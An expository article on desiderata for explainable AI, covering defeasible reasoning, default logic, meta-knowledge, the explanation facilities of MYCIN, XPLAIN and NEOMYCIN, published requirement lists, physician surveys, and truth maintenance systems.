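# Desiderata for explainable AI: defeasibility, contexts, meta-knowledge and justification

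## Explanation, justification and conclusions that can be withdrawn

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on how to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. These systems range from programs that follow fixed, written rules to neural networks that learn from data. Researchers often state their aims as desiderata, which are properties that a system or its explanations should have, such as fairness or clarity to a lay reader.

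Some less familiar desiderata come from older work on symbolic systems, which are programs that reason by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. Such a system should withdraw a conclusion when new information counts against it, and keep track of the context in which a statement holds. It should also record information about its own knowledge, such as where a fact came from. When a question has no clear answer, it should be able to give the arguments for and against each candidate answer. These abilities matter for explanation because people who ask why a system gave an answer often also ask what would change the answer and how far to trust it.

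### Trace, explanation and justification

Suppose a commuter who normally drives to work takes the train one morning. A log might show that the commuter opened a weather app, saw a forecast of snow, looked up the train times and left the house. This log is a trace, a record of the steps, and it can be complete without containing any reasons. If a colleague asks why the commuter came by train, "because of the snow" is an explanation, an account of how or why the decision came about. If the colleague then asks why snow is a reason to leave the car at home, the commuter might reply that the hill road ices over while the trains keep running. This reply is a justification, because it gives grounds for thinking that "take the train when it snows" is a good rule. The commuter may have followed the rule for years without thinking about ice. Similarly, a computer program can apply a rule correctly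 without containing its author's reason for writing it.

If the commuter actually took the train to finish a novel, the snow still justifies the choice, but it is a false explanation. The degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer is usually called faithfulness. People's explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful. Kampik and Gabbay, in *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, cite work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others showing that people tend to decide by intuition and look for a rational account afterwards, if someone wants one. Kampik and Gabbay give the example of the football coach José Mourinho, who once said that he would never join Tottenham because he loved the fans of its rival Chelsea too much. When he did join Tottenham in 2019, a journalist asked what had changed, and Mourinho replied that he had made the remark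 before Chelsea sacked him. This added fact makes his two positions logically consistent. Everyone in the room laughed, including Mourinho. A consistent story is easy to produce after a decision, so its consistency is weak evidence about what drove the decision.

### Reasoning that new information can overturn

In deductive reasoning, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If all mammals are warm-blooded and whales are mammals, it follows that whales are warm-blooded, whatever other premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a set of premises Γ entails p, then Γ together with any further premises Δ also entails p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts deductive arguments with arguments that are rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so their premises can be true and their conclusions false. Such conclusions are defeasible,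 meaning that they are reasonable on present information but more information may defeat them.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock notes that nobody can rationally drop the conclusion of a deductive argument without also dropping one of its premises. But someone who has concluded from seeing many white swans that all swans are white must drop that conclusion after meeting a black one, while keeping every premise, because the earlier swans were still white. Pollock argues that ordinary life depends on such defeasible reasoning. For example, a person who reads one clock tower and then turns to read another assumes that the first clock has not jumped in the meantime. In his view, people cannot originally learn from experience that things tend to keep their properties. They would have to recognise the same things again later, which already relies on those things having kept most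 of their properties.

A program can withdraw a conclusion and later restore it. Suppose a patient has a bacterial infection that penicillin normally clears, so a program recommends penicillin. The program then finds a penicillin allergy listed in the patient's record and withdraws the recommendation. The original premises are still true, since the patient has the infection and penicillin normally clears it. Next, an allergy test comes back negative and shows that the record was wrong, so the program recommends penicillin again. Philosophers call this last step reinstatement. Pollock analyses such cases by working backwards from the last argument in the chain. Nothing attacks the argument from the test, so it stands. It defeats the argument from the allergy, so there is no longer an undefeated argument against the original recommendation.

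The same patient illustrates three ways to attack an argument. The allergy is a reason to think that this patient should not receive penicillin, contrary to the program's recommendation. An attack that denies a conclusion in this way is called rebutting. The negative test contradicts the objection's premise, "this patient is allergic", and an attack on a premise is usually called undermining. The subtlest attack is undercutting. Suppose that nobody runs a test, but a clerk discovers that the allergy entry came from another patient's file. The discovery shows that the entry is no reason to believe in an allergy, but it gives no reason to believe that the patient can tolerate penicillin, since the patient might be allergic anyway. In Pollock's own example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert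 may still be right by accident, but his report is no longer a reason to believe the claim.

Under the simple rules above, the clerk's discovery reinstates the recommendation just as the negative test does. A doctor would want to know which had happened, because the negative test is evidence that the drug is safe for this patient, while the clerk's discovery leaves only an absence of evidence that it is dangerous. The doctor can't tell which it was from an explanation that mentions only the final recommendation.

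How an attack is classified depends partly on how much of the argument someone spells out. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013), a tutorial on a formal system for building and comparing arguments, gives the example of someone who believes that John was in Holland Park one morning, and therefore in London. A witness who places John in Amsterdam attacks a premise. If the believer adds that they saw John in the park, the same testimony attacks an intermediate conclusion drawn from the sighting. News that the witness is John's friend and has a reason to lie undercuts the testimony. Some logicians would avoid undercutting by adding a hidden premise, such as "witnesses normally tell the truth", and attacking that. Modgil and Prakken reply that such translations can give counterintuitive results, and that there is merit in modelling how people actually jump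 to conclusions and then argue about them.

Rebuttal also raises the question of which argument is stronger. If "give penicillin" and "do not give penicillin" contradict each other, each attacks the other, and the logic alone provides no reason to give the allergy priority. Pollock recommends withholding belief when opposing arguments are equally strong: if one reliable person reports rain and another reports none, a listener in a windowless room should form no view of the weather. The program would then stop recommending penicillin but would have no grounds for advising against it. To get the advice that a doctor expects, the designer has to state a preference, for example that a serious danger outweighs an ordinary benefit. Modgil and Prakken include such preferences in their framework, so an attack fails if the argument under attack is stronger. The preference is itself a claim, and somebody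 may reasonably ask for its justification.

### Default rules

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to write down common knowledge for machines. Birds fly, except for penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. If a programmer writes the exceptions into the rule, a program told only that Tweety is a bird cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because it would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, proposed rules of the form "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume..." With such a rule, the program can conclude that Tweety flies without ruling out every exception, but a known exception blocks the conclusion.

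In the fuller version, a default rule has a condition that must hold, a statement that must be consistent with everything else the program accepts, and a conclusion. In the most common form, the statement and the conclusion are the same. For the patient, the rule would be to recommend penicillin if the patient has this infection and recommending penicillin is consistent with everything accepted so far. (Reiter calls the consistency part the rule's "justification", a technical term that does not refer to reasons why the rule is right.) Because "everything accepted so far" includes conclusions from other default rules, two defaults may each block the other, which leaves two acceptable sets of conclusions that disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reading of default logic lets the reasoner pick either set, whereas Pollock would withhold belief. Reiter's logic,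 also according to the encyclopedia, cannot represent an undercutting attack, though later versions with priorities among the rules can. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) explicitly describes the results as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject.

If an airline's timetable lists no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, a traveller concludes that there is none. Reiter calls this default the closed-world assumption. Without it, the timetable would also have to list every pair of cities that has no direct flight. The assumption is safe only when the list is complete. A program that reads "no allergy recorded" as "no allergy" makes the same assumption about a medical record, even though medical records have gaps.

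### What a system can say about its own answer

To judge whether that assumption is safe, the program needs meta-knowledge about the record as well as the record's contents. Meta-knowledge is knowledge about one's own knowledge, including its sources, limits and reliability. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) includes it among sixteen desiderata for a trustworthy general AI. The clerk's discovery about the misfiled entry concerns provenance, the recorded origin of a fact or rule.

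A context is the time, place, belief system or fiction within which a statement holds. Standing up to cheer is good advice at a football match but bad advice in a lecture, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. A dose may be right for adults but wrong for infants. Arguments for and against are the reasons to accept or reject each possible answer, and a system that keeps them separate can show what it weighed. Lenat and Marcus mention some rules of thumb people use to weigh them, such as preferring recent arguments to stale ones and experts to novices. They also set a demanding standard for explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and receive more and more basic knowledge, down to first principles, with a source for each step.

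A symbolic program could in principle meet that standard for the penicillin case, because it would store the rule linking infection to drug separately and could log when it applied the rule. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has no such separate rule to look up. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts in small steps to improve its predictions over a huge quantity of text. What it has learned about penicillin is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, and none is labelled with its source. To answer a question, the model converts the text into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic, selects the next piece of text and repeats the process. An engineer could save all of those numbers as a kind of trace, but it would be a record of arithmetic. If a user asks why the model recommended penicillin, it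 generates the reply by the same kind of prediction, and the reply is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the recommendation. Many models write reasoning text before an answer, which can influence the answer, but this text is also generated and may omit factors that mattered. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected claim and received a reference to a nonexistent article, with real authors and a real journal. A system that searches the web can show the pages it retrieved, but those pages don't identify the sources of what the weights contributed.

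### Whose wishes, and demands on what

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) uses "desiderata" for the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands that people have regarding a system, and sorts those people into five classes, which can overlap. If a hospital adopts the penicillin program, the doctor is a user, who wants it to be usable and wants to trust it neither too much nor too little. The developers want to verify that it works as intended and to improve its performance. The patient is an affected party, with an interest in fair and ethical treatment. The hospital manager who installs it is a deployer, concerned with whether staff accept it and whether it complies with the law. Regulators want it to be trustworthy and want to know who is accountable when it fails.

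Langer and colleagues drew their list from more than 100 publications, most of which only asserted, without testing, that explainability would satisfy a given desideratum. Also, not every desideratum deserves to be satisfied. For example, a job applicant may want to know exactly why a selection test gave a low score, but a full answer could teach later applicants to game the test.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system has a property and whether people can tell that it does. Explanations can help people judge whether a system satisfies any given desideratum, but they often do little to make the system satisfy it. For example, a regulator who understands a lending program well may discover that it discriminates, but the program will keep discriminating until somebody changes it.

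*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, May 2026) develops this point with a taxonomy that classifies each desideratum by what it constrains, what purpose it serves and on what grounds people hold it. Fairness and safety constrain the AI system, so meeting them requires changing its design or training. Faithfulness constrains the method that produces explanations, while accessibility and low complexity constrain the explanation people read. Trust is a state of the people involved, and accountability depends on institutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that confusing these targets leads to misdirected work, such as trying to fix a biased system by improving its explanation screen. They also argue that the desiderata depend on one another, with trust and accountability depending on more basic properties such as faithfulness. These dependencies are the judgement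 of a small team from computer science and philosophy, who say that other analyses are possible and that large-scale testing has not yet been done.

Their vocabulary of about fifty desiderata has no entry for defeasibility or meta-knowledge. It includes "contextualization", but as a property of explanations. By their own test of what a desideratum constrains, withdrawing conclusions, reasoning within a context, tracking provenance and weighing arguments are all requirements for the system, and better wording in the explanation cannot meet them. Faithfulness is a separate requirement. A program that ignores allergy records could give a faithful explanation of its dangerous advice. A language model that rightly changes its recommendation after the allergy test could still give a false account of why.

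## MYCIN and XPLAIN: why a record of steps was not enough

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an early expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. Its designers thought that physicians would want reasons as well as good advice, so they let a physician interrupt a consultation and type WHY or HOW. The replies were accurate but much less useful than the designers had hoped. Efforts to improve them led to several new programs and to published lists of what an explanation should do.

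### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Each MYCIN rule linked conditions to a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The weight is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

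MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could establish an identity and checked their conditions. When it lacked the information to check a condition, it set a new goal of finding that information, either through further rules or by asking the physician. It recorded each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of them failed in a "history tree". It could print its rules in English because they used only 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks to fill in.

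In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established about the organism, which is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rest of its rule 37: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one goal higher, and MYCIN replies that it needs the category to find the organism's identity. HOW moves in the other direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites rule 27. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

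These answers are almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the explanation routines read the same rules that MYCIN applies. But they address only one meaning of "why". Clancey (1982) points out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN treated WHY as "How is this information useful?" and looked up which rule needed the fact and what that rule would conclude. Randall Davis, who developed this facility, had already noted that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other senses of the question, such as why a rule is right.

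### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that soon after joining the project in 1975, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN's rules did not mention bones or teeth. A physician who asked why MYCIN wanted the child's age could see the rule but not the reason for it. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar case, in which a rule for combining two antibiotics omits that they reinforce each other against a serious infection.

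The omission became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students remember a rule better when they know the reason for it. Also, as Clancey notes, an expert can use a rule's justification to break it in an unusual case. If a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work, a physician who knew that the danger was discoloured teeth might well accept it. The justification therefore helps identify what would defeat the rule. MYCIN could make such an exception only if somebody had written it into the rules.

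Clancey found that the experts had not consciously reasoned about bones and teeth, so the programmers had not left those steps out of the experts' reasoning. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. Adding the missing reasons to MYCIN would therefore have given users grounds for accepting or rejecting a rule, but it would not have made the program a more accurate model of an expert's thinking.

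The justification a rule needs depends on the kind of rule. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which can be justified simply as a fact about the world. Other rules followed from definitions or from the identifying features of a class of bacteria. Causal rules such as the tetracycline rule need more, and Clancey found no natural place to stop explaining them. Each step can be expanded into finer ones, and for tetracycline the expansion soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Lenat and Marcus want a system to support explanation at all these levels, an aim that Lenat pursued on a far larger scale in Cyc. Clancey observes that people usually stop asking once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable.

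But an explanation can satisfy people in this way and still be false. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial rather than viral or fungal meningitis. Clancey reports that biological research has discredited this account, though it is still a good memory aid.

### XPLAIN: a program that keeps its author's reasons

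At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), William Swartout was working on a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a family of heart drugs. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much of it is poisonous, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The program, which Swartout calls the old Digitalis Advisor, checked for signs of sensitivity and lowered the dose when it found any.

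One such sign is high blood calcium. The old program could describe how it checked for this by translating its own code into English. It set "the factor of reduction" for high calcium to 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, and to 1.00 otherwise. If the physician asked why it asked for the calcium level, it could reply only that it was trying to begin therapy, that checking sensitivities was one step, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

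Neither answer contains the medical reason. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. A patient with high calcium should therefore receive less digitalis. The programmer knew this, but the program could run without it. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

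The descriptions also contained clutter. In the account of how the program checked thyroid function, three of the four actions on the patient's data are bookkeeping, such as moving a condition from one internal list to another. The fourth sets a factor to 0.67, but the account never plainly states that the program will lower the dose. In informal trials in the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask him their questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which the program could have explained. One asked why it called for a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

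Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have a second program write the advisor and record why it wrote each part. XPLAIN starts with two separate bodies of medical knowledge. The first is the domain model, which contains causal facts. For example, high calcium, low potassium and a higher dose of digitalis can each increase the heart's tendency to develop a rival pacemaker, which can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. The domain model doesn't include what a physician should do. Swartout compares these facts to what medical students learn in class during their first two years.

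The second body of knowledge, the domain principles, corresponds to what students then learn by watching experienced staff on the wards. Each principle has a goal, a "domain rationale" and a general method. In the principle that matters here, the goal is to anticipate a drug's toxicity. The domain rationale is a pattern to look for among the causal facts: some finding in a patient causes a dangerous change, and more of the drug causes the same change. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise to maintain it. The principle mentions neither digitalis nor calcium, so it could apply to other drugs.

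The automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the writer, begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into more specific goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it finds this principle and searches the domain model for facts that fit the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both fit, so the writer makes a copy of the method for each, and the advisor will reduce the dose for either condition. Each copy creates smaller goals, such as finding out whether the patient's calcium is high. The writer keeps dividing goals until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication. It must also determine what the advisor should do for a patient with both conditions, and here it has the advisor reduce the dose twice, in sequence.

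The writer produces a working advisor and a refinement structure, the tree of goals that runs from "administer digitalis" down to the individual operations. MYCIN's history tree records what happened in one consultation, whereas the refinement structure records how the program was written. If a physician asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and builds an answer from what lies above it. It prints the higher goal (anticipating toxicity), then the rationale with the actual facts filled in (low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect), and then the method (so it will reduce the dose if potassium is low). If the physician then asks the same about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. It can also leave out bookkeeping steps, because the principles mark which steps are medically significant.

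Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to the refinement structure, since the routines that produced the English differed little from the old ones. The justifications are also faithful in an unusual sense, since XPLAIN prints the principle the writer actually used to derive the code. The medicine could still be wrong, because people had to supply the facts and principles. XPLAIN's sample answers also explain only why the dose should be lowered when calcium is high, not why the factor should be 0.75 rather than, say, 0.8.

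However, stating the causes explicitly can make a questionable classification easier to spot. The old program listed advanced age and thyroid function among the sensitivities. Swartout came to think they didn't belong there, because they tend to slow the kidneys' removal of the drug and do not make the heart more sensitive to it.

### Knowledge about how to reason

A physician may also want to know why a program asks its questions in a particular order. In one of MYCIN's rules, the first condition is that the infection is meningitis, and a later one is that it is bacterial. Settling the general question before the specific one is a sensible strategy, but it appears only in the order of the conditions, so MYCIN could not explain it. The order in which MYCIN tried competing rules was arbitrary because it followed the rules' numbers. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because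 rule 535 comes before rule 543. A physician reading the questions could not tell which parts of the order had a reason.

Davis took a step towards making such choices explicit in TEIRESIAS, a program that worked alongside MYCIN and helped experts to inspect and correct its rules. It used meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One was that, for a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before those that mention gram-positive rods. Because this preference was written in the same if-then form as the medical knowledge, a program could display it to a user. Such a rule is a modest form of meta-knowledge, since it concerns which parts of the system's own knowledge to use first.

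NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN by Clancey and his colleagues, extended the idea to the whole course of a diagnosis. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for carrying them out. None of the tasks or metarules mentions medicine. For example, one metarule directs the program to find out any fact that would help to characterise the finding it is considering. When a woman of 42 reports a headache, a stiff neck and nausea, NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is. If the physician asks why, it replies that it is trying to characterise the information it just received, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The physician can also ask for an abstract explanation that describes the strategy without the details of the case.

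This worked only for choices that the metarules controlled. Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN could not properly explain choices made by ordinary program code, so they rewrote two basic functions as tasks and metarules. Their trials also showed that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. The metarules themselves still had no justifications, so NEOMYCIN could describe its strategy but could not give reasons for it.

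Ten years later, Clancey saw a drawback to filling such gaps. The advice to ask a general question before a specific one is useful partly because it is vague. If a designer replaces it with the exact conditions under which it makes sense, such as being in a hurry or the specific finding being rare, the program has to check those conditions every time and may fail to apply the advice where it would have helped. By then Clancey had also come to think of a justification as a record of what was wrong with the previous version of a rule, given how people had been using it, rather than as an objective statement of why the rule is true.

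### Lists of requirements, with fidelity first

XPLAIN's successor was the Explainable Expert Systems framework, a set of tools for building expert systems that can explain themselves. Moore and Paris, who worked on the framework, set out nine requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991). They drew these from studies of how people explain things to each other and from their own experience of building systems.

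| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Explanations accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning |
| Knowledge from multiple sources | The system has definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of its run, and can choose among them |
| Naturalness | Explanations follow normal patterns of human discourse, and those in one dialogue fit together |
| Responsiveness | The system answers follow-up questions and offers another explanation if the first one fails |
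| Flexibility | The system has several ways to answer the same question |
| Sensitivity | Explanations take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem, and the conversation so far |
| Extensibility | Developers can easily add new types of question and new ways of answering |
| Portability | The same explanation component works for different subjects, and developers can adapt it to each |
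| Adaptive capabilities | The system improves its ways of explaining through experience with users |

A program that advised programmers on style shows how some of these work together. It recommended replacing one command with another because the replacement worked on any "generalized variable". If its record of the user did not include that term, it added a definition. It also saved its plan for the explanation, including the alternatives it could have chosen, so that it could respond sensibly if the user did not understand.

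In their 1993 chapter *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems*, Swartout and Moore gave a shorter list of five desiderata: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. Sufficiency means that the system contains enough knowledge to answer the questions people ask, and the tetracycline rule lacked that knowledge. Low construction overhead and efficiency mean that explanation should not make a system much harder to build or much slower to run. Much of what Moore and Paris list separately, such as naturalness and sensitivity, comes under understandability.

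Both lists begin with fidelity, the expert-systems term for faithfulness. Moore and Paris put it first because people can't trust an explanation without it. Most of the other requirements help an explanation get its message across, but if the message is wrong, a clear, well-tailored explanation will mislead people more than a clumsy one.

This is why Moore and Paris reject canned text, sentences that a programmer writes in advance for the program to display. If a programmer attaches the sentence "I reduce the dose when calcium is above 10" to the calcium check, and a colleague later changes the limit to 11, the program will still display the old sentence and won't detect the mismatch. Swartout adds that the programmer would have to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. The program also can't draw analogies or change the level of detail, because it processes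 all stored sentences in much the same way, whatever they mean.

Moore and Paris therefore require a system to generate its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems. They reject templates for the same reason they reject canned text. MYCIN's templates were safer than whole canned sentences because each one described a basic function, so the English changed whenever an expert changed a rule. But a template would still become wrong if a programmer changed what the function did. Designers of either kind of system could try to build in fidelity, whereas researchers have to test for it in the self-explanations of language models.

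Commercial tools mostly followed MYCIN rather than XPLAIN. Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial tools for building expert systems adopted explanations based on traces, and that most described their rules with canned text. According to Gilbert's (1989) review of the field, *Explanation and dialogue*, traces helped engineers correct a system's rules but had limited value for most users. Early traces were long and repetitive, gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview, and took no account of what the user already knew.

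### What users said and did

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that give medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and answered before it began. The other 61 were the 41% who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on such systems from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions about diagnosis and treatment came first, averaging 1.42. The demand that systems "display an understanding of their own medical knowledge", which is close to a demand for meta-knowledge, came third at 0.99. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45.

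The physicians were rejecting a demand for perfection, so the last figure does not mean that they cared little about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that the physicians would accept a system that performed as well as a human expert. The survey had no question about whether a good explanation should give steps, strategy or medical reasons. More than half of the sample had chosen to attend a computing course, and almost all had academic ties. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole profession, although they see no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey.

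*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three kinds of explanation. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which provided traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that users need more than a record of steps, though the experiment tested only 20 people in one profession.

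A persuasive justification could also lead an auditor to accept a wrong conclusion, so acceptance is not the same as good judgement. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. Users in those fields would also find it hardest to notice that a convincing justification had misled them.

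## Truth maintenance systems: storing reasons so that conclusions can be withdrawn

MYCIN kept a record of its steps so that it could answer questions about them. A program can also use such a record to revise its conclusions. If it stores what each conclusion depends on, it can withdraw every conclusion that a new fact undermines and keep the rest. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a program of this kind, which he called a truth maintenance system. It is part of a larger program, which draws inferences and reports each one to it. The truth maintenance system stores the inferences and determines which conclusions they currently support.

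### Nodes and justifications

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes the basic parts of a truth maintenance system. Each statement is a node, which is "in" if the program currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. A justification consists of an in-list, an out-list and a conclusion. If every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out, the conclusion must be in. A justification with an empty out-list is an ordinary step of argument, while one with an entry on its out-list works like a default rule.

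Suppose a program helps people find electrical faults at home, and somebody is about to switch on a reading lamp. The program assumes that the socket has power unless the circuit breaker has tripped, and that the bulb works unless it is broken.

| Node | Must be in | Must be out | At first | After the user reports a tripped breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breaker has tripped | (no justification yet) | | out | in |
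| The bulb is broken | (no justification yet) | | out | out |
| The socket has power | | The breaker has tripped | in | out |
| The bulb works | | The bulb is broken | in | in |
| The lamp will light | The socket has power; the bulb works | | in | out |

At first nothing supports either fault, so both faults are out, both assumptions are in, and "the lamp will light" is in. When the user reports that the breaker has tripped, the program gives the node for "the breaker has tripped" a justification with two empty lists, which makes the node a premise. "The socket has power" loses its only valid justification and becomes out, and so does "the lamp will light." "The bulb works" does not depend on the breaker, so it stays in.

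If the user asks why the program no longer concludes that there will be light, it can trace the justifications back. The conclusion needed power at the socket, the program assumed power only as long as the breaker had not tripped, and the user has just said that the breaker tripped. Once the user resets the breaker, the program deletes the premise that it tripped, and the old conclusion returns without any new inference because its justification is still stored. These explanations are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's, and they have the same gap, since the system doesn't store why a tripped breaker counts against power at the socket.

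A belief that is "out" lacks support but is not necessarily false. After the report, the program has no grounds for expecting the lamp to light, but it has not concluded that the lamp will stay dark. If the lamp also had a charged battery, a second justification could keep the belief that it will light "in".

The system must also prevent conclusions from supporting themselves. Suppose someone adds the sensible rule that if the lamp will light, the socket has power. When the breaker trips, "the socket has power" and "the lamp will light" could each stay in because of the other, with every individual justification satisfied. Doyle's system therefore requires each accepted node to have a noncircular argument that starts from premises or from assumptions whose out-lists contain only nodes that are out. Neither node has such an argument here, so both go out. The circular rules can stay in the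 store, and Doyle notes that they arise naturally in most problems.

As with Reiter's default rules, two assumptions can block each other, so some sets of justifications allow more than one acceptable labelling. The system then approximates the labelling that changes the fewest beliefs, because finding it exactly takes too long. Other sets allow no acceptable labelling, for example when the only justification for a statement requires that same statement to be out.

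### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

Suppose the breaker is on again and the user presses the switch, but the lamp stays dark. "The lamp stayed dark" becomes a premise, while "the lamp will light" is still in. The truth maintenance system treats nodes as bare symbols and can't detect the conflict, so the larger program has to record it by adding a contradiction node with both of them on its in-list.

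When that node comes in, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces its justifications back to the underlying assumptions, which are the nodes that currently depend on something being out. Here they are "the socket has power" and "the bulb works". The procedure picks one, say "the socket has power", and defeats it by justifying a node on its out-list. In this case the node is "the breaker has tripped", and its justification is that the bulb works and the lamp stayed dark. "The socket has power" then goes out, and so do the expectation of light and the contradiction.

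The choice of culprit was arbitrary, since a broken bulb would explain the dark lamp equally well. But the new justification mentions the bulb, so a wrong choice is easy to correct. If the user finds that the bulb is broken, the system marks "the bulb works" as out, the conclusion that the breaker tripped loses its support, and the system assumes again that there is power. The procedure can only defeat assumptions, so a contradiction that follows from premises alone stays in the store. Doyle complains that many accounts wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent.

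Following the dependencies also saves work. A simpler method is to undo the most recent choice after each failure, whether or not that choice contributed to the failure. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, De Kleer (1986) works through a small puzzle in which trying every combination takes 24 computationally demanding calculations. Undoing the latest choice reduces this to 14, but he shows that eight of those were still avoidable.

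### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

De Kleer wrote programs that located faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, then looks for the assumption that the measurements contradict. He found Doyle's design frustrating for this work because it holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. A technician wants to compare "the breaker has tripped" with "the bulb is broken" before choosing a test, but Doyle's system must adopt one of them and cannot switch efficiently between them.

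De Kleer's version keeps the justifications and adds a label to every node, listing the smallest sets of assumptions under which the node's statement holds. Let P stand for the assumption that the socket has power and B for the assumption that the bulb works. The program has two rules for a lamp that stays dark: if the bulb works, the breaker has tripped, and if the socket has power, the bulb is broken.

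| Statement | Before the test | After the lamp stays dark | After a radio plays in the same socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The socket has power | {P} | {P} | always |
| The bulb works | {B} | {B} | none |
| The lamp will light | {P, B} | none | none |
| The breaker has tripped | none | {B} | none |
| The bulb is broken | none | {P} | always |

The dark lamp shows that P and B cannot both be true. The system records {P, B} as a "nogood" and removes it from every label, without having to decide which assumption is false. Both diagnoses remain available, each with the assumption it depends on. If the user then plugs a radio into the socket and it plays, the socket has power under any assumptions. B alone is now a nogood, so the bulb must be broken.

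The system calculates a conclusion's label by combining the labels of the nodes the conclusion depends on. In de Kleer's example, x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. Combining one set from each gives four candidates for y = 0: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system has already recorded {A, B, E} as a nogood, so it drops the second candidate, which contains it. It also drops the third, which is the first plus an unnecessary assumption. Circular arguments do no harm, because going round the loop only produces the same set or a larger one containing it, and neither adds anything to the label.

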